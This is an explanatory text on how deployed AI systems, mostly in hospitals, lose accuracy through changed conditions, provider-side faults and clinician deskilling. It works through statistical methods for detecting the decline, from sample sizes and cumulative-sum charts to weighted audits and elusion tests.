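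Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts were surely right. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. But nurses have to respond to every alert, and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes the surge as a likely cause of disrupted care. Michigan's staff acted within weeks, but they might have taken much longer to notice if the alerts had dropped off instead.

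### When the provider changes the system

CAN and the sepsis alert stayed the same while the conditions around them changed. A language model that a hospital uses over the internet can also go wrong because the system itself changes, even if the patients and questions stay the same.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a rare detailed account of such a decline, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. From 5 August, its servers mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong machines, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes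 made the system miss the most likely next word. Anthropic had fixed most of these problems by the middle of September.

Those percentages count misrouted requests, and many of the answers may have been usable. For a hospital that sent 1,000 requests a day, 0.8% would mean eight requests a day whose answers might be worse than usual, and none would be labeled as misrouted.

Users complained before Anthropic understood what was happening. Its tests missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit which conversations its engineers can read, which made examples harder to find.

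If a hospital's patients change, for example because a new clinic opens and the average age falls by ten years, staff can see the change in the records. They can also rerun last year's cases to confirm that the model still gives the same answers. If the provider alters the system, staff see nothing unusual in the records, and any trial the hospital ran beforehand tested a version it no longer uses. The change can also reach every customer on the same day, leaving no neighbouring hospital on the old version for comparison.

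Hospitals can sometimes ask a provider to keep them on a fixed version of a model. That protects them from planned updates, but it would not have helped here, because Anthropic hadn't released a new version. The faults were in the systems that run the model.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

People's performance can also decline. If an AI points out every suspicious growth, a doctor may gradually look less carefully and then do worse when the AI is off.

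The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

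Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The published counts show where it happened:

| | Before AI | After AI, with it off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
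| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Centre 3 accounts for about half of the missing detections. The two centres that started highest fell furthest, as one would expect if their rates had been high by chance in the autumn and then returned to normal. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also suggest that centres with better endoscopists had more skill to lose, which fits the data equally well. The pattern is similar when the endoscopists are grouped by sex. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

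The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was nearly the same in both periods, and the endoscopists found six cancers in the first and eight in the second.

### What else could explain the fall

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the four centres introduced the AI, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

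Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this workload could itself have lowered detection, since busier doctors have less time and get tired. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues found that the fall remained after they adjusted for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

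Withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, might have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report it. A short withdrawal would still be ambiguous, because a complacent endoscopist may hurry as much as an overworked one. A better check would have been a comparison with a few centres that had the same increase in patients over the same months but didn't use AI.

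On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is better than on days without AI but below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Randomised trials usually find that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. Either the AI made the endoscopists so much less attentive that they did no better with its help than they had alone, or something unrelated to the AI lowered detection on both kinds of day. The workload explanation fits this pattern and doesn't require any loss of skill.

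Budzyń and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion from the same numbers that many randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the comparison group had been using AI on other patients and had got worse at working without it. That would be an important flaw, but Zhou objects that nobody can tell without checking whether each trial's comparison group had used AI.

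Whatever caused the decline in the Polish figures, a centre that began keeping records only after buying the AI would have missed it. Without the earlier figure of 28.4%, the centre would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and reported a success.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a real skill in three months, and thinks the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. That would be no better for patients today, but a reminder to look carefully might restore a habit, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

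Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. They seemed to be waiting for the AI to point something out. This is some evidence of a change of habit, but the experiment measured them while the AI was on, so it can't show whether the change lasted after it was turned off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading, "skill reallocation", in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They believe the Polish study shows this already happening, but the study contains no sign of it. If the endoscopists had been using their attention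 better, they might have found more advanced adenomas, but they found the same number.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a companion commentary in which Omer Ahmad of University College London calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work more modestly, and more accurately, as "hypothesis-generating".

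### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the idea in Norway with a different design. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen endoscopists carried out 5,013 examinations in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

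| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group improved with AI. After the AI was removed, and adjusting for differences between patients, neither group differed from its starting point by more than chance would explain. But the confidence interval for the experienced group still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

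Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, and the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect might fade once people stop using AI. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegians mostly ignored the AI. They did not benefit from it even while they had it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. People who mostly ignore a tool have little reason to lose skill through it. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about experts who do come to rely on AI. The inexperienced group's first and last phases were about a year and a half apart, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

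A Japanese study is closer to the Polish conditions, because its endoscopists worked both with and without AI for three years. It covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving in examinations without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. This is evidence against the idea that skill drops whenever people alternate between working with and without AI. But gains from three years of practice can hide a loss of skill even more easily than gains from eighteen months can.

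Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the same study found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the AI's many marks on trivial growths distract endoscopists from serious ones. The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for an AI's marks to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. Their answer is more plausible than the idea that experienced doctors overlooked growths that size. But it also weakens their study, because if the groups differed in how many patients had cancer, they may also have differed in how many had adenomas.

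Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The article's headline describes the early results as "not good". *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, uses the word "inconsistent", which is more accurate for colonoscopy. A randomised trial could settle whether using AI weakens endoscopists' skills by giving some of them AI for a year and others none, then testing everyone without it.

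### How common decline is

Nobody knows what share of deployed systems get worse, because nobody has followed a representative sample of them. Published cases are a poor guide because hospitals that check their models and find no change have little to write about, and those that never check can't report a decline. CAN is useful because the researchers would have had a result to report whether or not performance declined. It showed no measurable decline for two years and then a modest one. A simple model in a large, stable health service can evidently run for some time without much harm, but this may not hold for a small hospital about to replace its scanners.

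Changes around an unchanged model are the best-documented cause of decline. For CAN, the sepsis alert and the mammography AI, researchers had counts from before and after the change and knew that the model itself had stayed the same. The mammography AI began to recall about three times as many women after a software upgrade on the scanners. Faults on the provider's side are harder to count because outsiders depend on companies to disclose them. Anthropic traced its faults to particular changes on particular days, which is stronger evidence of cause than any of the hospital studies have, but it covers only one company's service over a few weeks.

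Of the three, loss of human skill has the weakest evidence. It would also be the most awkward to discover late, since hospitals count on their doctors to take over when an AI fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Switching it off does little harm if its benefit is small, as it seems to be for experienced endoscopists. Where the AI helps a lot, doctors would miss some disease in each session without it, so simulated cases would be a better way to practise.

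## Checking a sample of outputs: how many, which ones, and when to raise an alarm

To catch such a decline while it is happening, a service has to count errors itself, usually by having experts check a sample of outputs.

In this example, an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month. The service draws 5% of them at random, and an expert decides each of these 500 cases again without seeing the AI's answer. The review has to be blind because experts who see a wrong answer first often accept it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists and found that they mostly monitored AI by comparing its output with the radiologist's report afterwards. This comparison is blind only if the radiologist wrote the report without the AI. The calculations below also assume that the expert is right and that every reviewed case gets an answer.

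The sample must include decisions that the AI makes alone, since those mistakes may not show up anywhere else. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases some changes to its AI after only automatic tests, then audits a random share of those releases. Auditing 40% of them caught a simulated fault in 96% of runs. A cheaper monitor, based on the results of ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, caught it in 1.7% of runs.

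### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the expert finds no errors in 500 reviews. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is the upper 95% bound on the error rate. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of reviews.)

The AI could therefore still be making 60 errors a month. That may be tolerable if the errors are unnecessary appointments. But in a screening programme where 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, 60 errors could mean the AI misses three out of four cancers. A random sample of 500 women would include only about four with cancer, too few to rule this out.

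A service that checks a sample every month is also more likely to get a clean one by chance. An AI with an error rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of a clean sample in any given month, and a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The service should pool the results from all months instead of quoting the best month. Twelve clean months in a row give 6,000 reviews without an error, which lowers the upper bound on the error rate to 0.05%.

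### How many reviews it takes to notice a rise

Suppose the AI normally errs in 2% of cases, and the service wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. The service accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the rise.

In *n* reviews, the number of errors averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm line has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the old average. To catch the rise 80% of the time, the new average has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above the line. Writing p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, and solving for *n*, gives

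n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

For 2% and 4%, the two square roots are 0.14 and 0.196. The bracket comes to (0.230 + 0.165)/0.02, or about 19.7, and its square is about 390. The same formula gives very different answers for other rises:

| Rise in the error rate | Reviews needed | Time at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 390 | Under a month |
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 1.6 months |
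| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 2.8 months |
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 8,000 | 16 months |

In each row where the error rate doubles, the reviewed cases would contain about 8 errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new one. The strength of the evidence depends on how many errors the expert sees, and when errors are rare, almost all the decisions the expert reviews are correct.

A monthly random sample therefore works for errors that affect at least 1% of decisions, but not for rare misses. If 10 of the 10,000 decisions are severe errors, a 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Detecting a doubling of these errors within a month would require reviewing 8,000 decisions, or 80% of the total, so using the AI would save little.

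The figure of 390 also applies only if the service knows the old rate exactly. If the service has to estimate both rates from samples, it needs about 900 reviews from each period.

Much smaller samples can be enough for easier questions. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a plan to measure whether readers agree with an AI more or less over time, using 18 chest X-rays per reader at each of ten time points. That should be enough to detect a moderate shift in agreement, but not to monitor the AI's errors, because 18 cases from an AI with a 2% error rate would usually include no errors.

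### What goes wrong with weekly checks

At a normal error rate of 2%, 500 reviews a month will contain an average of 10 errors. If the service raises an alarm at 16 or more, it has just under a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and about an 85% chance of catching a doubled error rate.

Suppose a manager doesn't want to wait for the end of the month, so she checks the running total every Friday against the 5% limit for that number of reviews. Each check on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the total only has to cross the limit once to cause one. Over four weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12%. If she keeps adding to the same total for a year, it is roughly a quarter, and if she never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain.

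Starting a fresh total every week is worse. With 52 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. With the monthly test, it is about 44%. A service that investigates several false alarms a year will probably start to ignore alarms, so it needs a method designed for repeated testing.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct decision.

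The weights depend on the two error rates the service wants to tell apart. An error is twice as likely at a rate of 4% as at 2%, so each error adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, to the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 4% (96% against 98%), so each one adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.0206. The service resets the score to zero if it falls below zero, and investigates if it reaches a threshold, here 4.

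A short run might look like this:

| Reviews | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct decisions | −1.03, then reset | 0 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 correct decisions | −0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 0.97 |
| 10 correct decisions | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 1.46 |

About 34 correct decisions cancel one error. At the normal rate there are 49 correct decisions for every error, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 4% there are only 24, so it climbs. The average gain per review is then 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079, and 4 divided by 0.0079 gives roughly 500 reviews until the alarm. (This is slightly pessimistic. The reset limits how far the score can fall, and an exact calculation gives a little over 400.)

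Without the reset, a good year would leave the score far below zero, and the AI would have to make many errors before the score returned to its starting value.

Engineers judge such charts by their average run length. As *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) explains, this measures both how long the chart runs before a false alarm and how fast it detects a real change. With a threshold of 4, the chart in the example gives a false alarm about once in 9,000 reviews, or every 18 months. The monthly test gives one about every 21 months, but it takes about 590 reviews on average to detect the doubled rate, even if the rise begins on the first of the month. The chart detects the rise faster because it can raise the alarm on any day.

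Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) tested thresholds on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs each and a shift planted in every run. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, and the chart still detected the shift in 38 of the 48 runs, down from 41. The average delay rose from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9. That looks like a good tradeoff for an AI whose errors do slow, reversible harm.

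The chart also depends on a guess about how bad the decline will be. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warns that a wrong guess can cause false alarms and long delays, and proposes a chart for surgical outcomes that doesn't require a guess. In the running example, if the error rate rises only to 3%, a chart tuned to 4% needs more than 1,000 reviews on average to raise an alarm.

The chart is slow to detect an increase in rare errors, whatever the threshold. By the same simple calculation, a chart tuned to detect a rise from 1 to 2 errors per 1,000, with the same threshold of 4, would need about 10,000 reviews, or 20 months.

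### Tests that stay valid at every look

The chart in the example will eventually give a false alarm, even if the AI never gets worse. Some sequential tests can limit the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm to 5%, however often someone checks the results.

These tests work like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the AI's error rate is above 2%. She doubles her money with each error and loses about 2% of it with each correct decision. If the error rate is 2%, the bet is fair, because each review multiplies her money on average by 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98, which is almost exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. So if the service raises the alarm at £20, it can check her balance every day for ten years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the error rate is 4% from the start, she reaches £20 after about 400 reviews.

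The logarithm of her balance is the CUSUM score without the reset, and the alarm at £20 corresponds to a threshold of 3. Because nothing resets her balance, her losses build up while performance is normal. After a year of 6,000 reviews at the normal rate, her balance will be so small that it takes about 4,800 reviews at 4% just to win back her £1. This kind of test works well right after a known event, such as a software update, when the service can start a new bet. For a decline that might begin at any time, the CUSUM chart is better, provided the service can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

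Statisticians can also run such a bet against every possible error rate at once. The rates that no bet has yet refuted form an interval that is valid at every look, called a confidence sequence. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used one to audit 33,403 species labels on Kenyan wildlife records. They wanted to know the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, and compared how many expert reviews each method needed:

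| Method | Valid at every look? | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Serfling's bound, a cautious fixed-sample formula | No | 4,154 |
| Older confidence sequence | Yes | 4,021 |
| Wald's formula, an approximation for large samples | No | 1,481 |
| New method, random sampling | Yes | 814 |
| New method, weighted sampling | Yes | 603 |

The new method needs fewer reviews than the ordinary formula, despite its stronger guarantee, because it predicts which labels are wrong. It bases these predictions on what experts have already found at each camera station, and errors in this dataset cluster by station. On two of the other three datasets that Lin and colleagues tried, where this kind of information helped less, Wald's formula needed fewer reviews than the new method. A hospital whose AI errors are spread evenly should not expect as large a reduction in reviews as in Kenya.

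### Choosing which cases to review

Experts find more errors if they review the cases where errors are likely, such as those in which the AI had low confidence. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions look risky and that the service reviews 200 of these and 300 of the rest:

| | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 200 (1 in 5) | 22 | 5 | 110 |
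| Other | 9,000 | 300 (1 in 30) | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | | 200 |

The expert finds 25 errors in 500 reviews, but this 5% rate is not the error rate for all decisions, because the sample overrepresents risky cases. The inverse-probability correction counts each error as one divided by that case's chance of review. An error in a risky case counts as 5 and any other error as 30, which gives an estimated 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2%. The service must record each case's chance of review when it draws the sample, and every chance must be above zero.

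This weighted sample estimates the overall error rate only slightly more precisely than a random sample of 500. Its main benefit is an estimate for the risky group that is about twice as precise, because the expert sees 200 risky cases instead of 50. If the sample were weighted too heavily toward risky cases, with 400 of them and 100 others, the overall estimate would be less precise than one from a random sample, because each error found among the others would count as 90 errors.

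Neyman allocation, the best split for estimating the overall rate, gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Here that means reviewing about 130 risky cases and 370 others. Lin and colleagues use a version of this rule and always choose part of the sample at random, in case their predictions are wrong. An older method that sampled labels in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong usually missed the target on the Kenyan data even after 5,000 reviews, though it also differed in other ways.

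Weighting the sample toward risky cases matters much more when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 decisions each month are severe errors and that 8 of those are among the 1,000 risky cases. A random sample of 500 would contain one severe error every two months on average. If the expert instead reviewed 450 risky cases and 50 others, she would find three or four a month and notice a doubling after two or three months instead of 16. But she would almost certainly miss the two severe errors that look safe, which are the kind an AI makes when it is confidently wrong.

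Reviewing cases where two judges disagree is a good way to find errors, but it misses the errors that both judges make. In the earlier example of an expert and an AI judging 100 cases, the disagreements contained seven of the AI's ten errors, and the other three were in cases where the expert agreed with it. If the two judges' errors become more correlated, disagreements become rarer, and staff who review only disagreements will think performance has improved.

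Small groups of patients need their own quota. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions each month concern patients with dark skin, a 5% random sample includes five of them, and collecting the 390 reviews needed to detect a doubling from 2% to 4% in that group would take six and a half years. Reviewing all 100 each month shortens this to four months. It adds only 95 reviews to the monthly total, and each of these cases then has a weight of 1 in the overall estimate.

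A service that doesn't know where its errors are can start with a pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses one to decide whether reviewers should next check the records an AI flagged or those it left unflagged. For LinkedIn records labelled by the language model Qwen, a pilot of 350 reviews found 62 misses and 8 false flags, so the next reviews should go to unflagged records. But small pilots can mislead. In one synthetic test, misses caused 12% of the bias in the results, but the estimate was 45% with 400 reviews and still 21% with 1,500.

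The best sample also depends on how serious each error is. In the Kenyan project, landowners could earn money for the diversity of wildlife on their land. The diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common antelopes hardly changes the score. Lin and colleagues therefore prioritise reviewing labels whose correction could change the score most. A hospital could similarly give a possible missed cancer more weight than a possible unnecessary appointment.

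Some audits aim to correct decisions before they take effect rather than to measure the error rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the AI's confidence to choose cases for review, and tries to keep the share of uncorrected errors below a limit with as few reviews as possible. This approach is close to deferral. The difficulty, as with any audit, is that the service learns whether a decision was wrong only if somebody reviews it.

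### Combining an automatic grader with expert reviews

A second AI can grade all 10,000 decisions cheaply, but it makes its own mistakes. *RadCoT*, an automatic checker for radiology reports, missed about a quarter of complex interpretation errors. A service that relied on such a grader alone would get a precise but inaccurate estimate of the error rate.

Prediction-powered estimation uses the expert's reviews to measure the grader's bias and then removes it:

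| | All 10,000 decisions | The 500 reviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the grader | 300 (3.0%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| Errors according to the expert | Unknown | 10 (2.0%) |

On the reviewed cases, the grader overestimates the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from its estimate for all decisions gives 2.4%. The expert's 500 reviews alone would have given 2.0%, but the grader flagged a smaller share of those 500 than of the rest, so the sample probably happened to contain slightly too few errors.

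If the AI starts making a kind of error the grader can't detect, the expert's count rises while the grader's stays the same, which increases the correction and therefore the estimate. The method stays unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the expert's cases are a random sample.

A bad grader can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 2% and the grader catches 80% of its errors. The table gives the number of expert reviews that would be equally precise without a grader:

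| Correct decisions the grader wrongly flags | Full correction, as above | Grader given the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 650 | 930 |
| 3% | 280 | 670 |

With full correction, using the worse grader wastes almost half of the 500 expert reviews. To fix this, the service can multiply the grader's scores by a number below 1 when calculating both the overall rate and the correction. It can estimate the best number from earlier cases.

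In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this estimate with an alarm that stays valid however often the results are checked. At each step they use one case with a true answer and 15 judged only by the grader. They compare the lowest plausible value of the average error rate so far with the highest plausible value of the original rate, so the test allows for uncertainty in both rates.

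In one experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the grader and about step 530 without it, so the grader saved only about 30 of 530 expert answers. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no expert answers never raised the alarm.

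Most of the delay had other causes. There was only one expert answer per step, and the average rose slowly because it included the good early period. The standard setting in these experiments also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

Few such methods have a track record in real use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine tested the method or tool in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

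### The elusion test in legal discovery

Lawyers have audited discarded documents for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, a classifier learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are probably relevant, and nobody reads most of the others. The elusion test draws a random sample from the discarded documents, and a lawyer counts how many are relevant. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that a federal court in Illinois required the test in 2018 even where the parties had used keyword searches instead of a classifier, and considered the extra work reasonable.

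A 2023 patent case shows what the test can miss. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes how the company Deal Genius discarded 590,706 documents after keyword searches and manual review. It then sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones. This elusion rate of 0.08% was far below 2%, the level under which some parties agree in advance to stop searching.

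But 0.08% of 590,706 is about 490 documents, and with only two found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800. Deal Genius had just handed over 54 documents from the same searches. One more search of the discarded set then turned up 28 relevant documents. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, ordered the company to review 50 more.

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The other side in a lawsuit cares more about recall (also called sensitivity), the share of all relevant documents that the search found. When the discarded set is huge, recall can be poor even if the elusion rate is tiny.

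Many lawyers use a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents give a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and describes an "odd fixation" on the number. That margin applies to elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people for quoting such margins as if they applied to recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found.

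Suppose a search finds 800 relevant documents and discards 95,000 others. A sample of 2,400 discarded documents contains five relevant ones. The best estimate is that the search missed about 200 relevant documents, for a recall of 80%. But the confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 64 to 460, so recall could be from 63% to 93%.

According to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the right sample size depends on the number of relevant documents found, the number of documents discarded, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion rate. If the search above must reach 75% recall, it can miss at most 267 relevant documents, or 0.28% of the documents it discarded. If the true elusion rate is 0.2%, showing with 95% confidence and 80% power that it is below 0.28% takes a sample of about 19,000 documents, eight times the usual size.

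The calculation also assumes that the 800 documents really are relevant and that lawyers did not wrongly reject others. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers have already reviewed. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, recommends sampling from all documents when in doubt.

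Repeated checking distorts these tests too. In many reviews, lawyers estimate recall after each batch of documents and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves that true recall then tends to fall short of the target, because random error can push the estimate up to the target too early. In the paper's simplest example, the target is 50%, and average recall at the stopping point is about 45% when the estimate comes from ten relevant documents and 49.5% when it comes from 100. A hospital that tests an AI repeatedly until it passes will overrate the AI for the same reason.

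Nash and colleagues propose randomly checking cleared chest X-rays, which is an elusion test. At the accuracy they report, and if 40% of X-rays are abnormal, about 1% to 2% of cleared X-rays would be abnormal. Reviewing 500 would therefore find between 5 and 12 misses, enough to notice a doubling of the miss rate within a month or two. In the breast screening example at the start, the reader cleared 970 women and missed two cancers, so a random 500 cleared scans would contain about one miss. The same audit would take more than half a year to show a doubling there, even if the expert checking the scans could recognise every missed cancer. Nash and colleagues also suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays to read, because those who see only abnormal ones may gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like.

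### Matching the sample to the error

| Kind of error | What to review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common, affecting 1% of decisions or more | A random sample, with a cumulative-sum chart | Small rises take months to show |
| Concentrated in cases that look risky | More of the risky cases, with the inverse-probability correction | Confident errors get few reviews |
| Confined to a small group of patients | All or most cases in that group | Very small groups still take years |
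| Made by only one of two judges | All disagreements, plus some agreements | Shared errors are hard to find |
| Recognisable by a machine | Everything by an automatic grader, plus a random expert sample | A poor grader adds little |
| Relevant cases among those the AI discarded | A random sample of discarded cases, sized for recall | Needs huge samples when misses are rare |
| Sudden, after a known change | A random sample from the day of the change, with a new sequential test | Slow if the decline starts much later |
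| Rare, severe and without warning signs | No affordable sample; follow up what happens to patients | Results may take years |

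## Monitoring when the right answers are missing or distorted

Expert reviews are expensive and outcomes can take years, so services also look for signs of decline that they can compute immediately from the AI's inputs and outputs. Even when a service has right answers, the AI's advice may have distorted them.

### Monitoring without right answers

Most label-free monitoring compares the cases an AI receives now, or the scores it gives them, with a baseline from a period when it worked well. Suppose 70% of last year's scans scored below 3, but only 55% of this month's do, a gap of 15 percentage points. The largest such gap at any score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of numbers are. If 15 points is the largest gap and there are 500 scans from each period, the service would raise an alarm, because the largest gap would reach 9 points by chance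 less than 5% of the time.

Images have too many pixels to compare this way. The classifier two-sample test instead trains a second model to tell old scans from new ones. If nothing has changed, this model should do no better than guessing. If it correctly labels 60 of 100 scans that it wasn't trained on, the scans have probably changed, because guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time.

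These comparisons help only if a change in the cases means a change in accuracy. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn that many changes do no harm and some failures cause no visible change. If a hospital opens a clinic for younger patients, the average risk score will fall and the alarm may sound, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

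Another approach estimates accuracy from the AI's confidence. If its confidence is 95% on each of 800 scans and 70% on each of another 200, it should be right on 760 + 140 = 900 of them, or 90%. If a new scanner produces blurrier images and the split becomes 500 and 500, the estimate falls to 82.5%. This works only if the AI is still well calibrated, and the veterans' risk score no longer was by 2020. Its average prediction had stayed the same while fewer veterans died or went into hospital, so an estimate based on those predictions would probably have missed the rise in false alarms.

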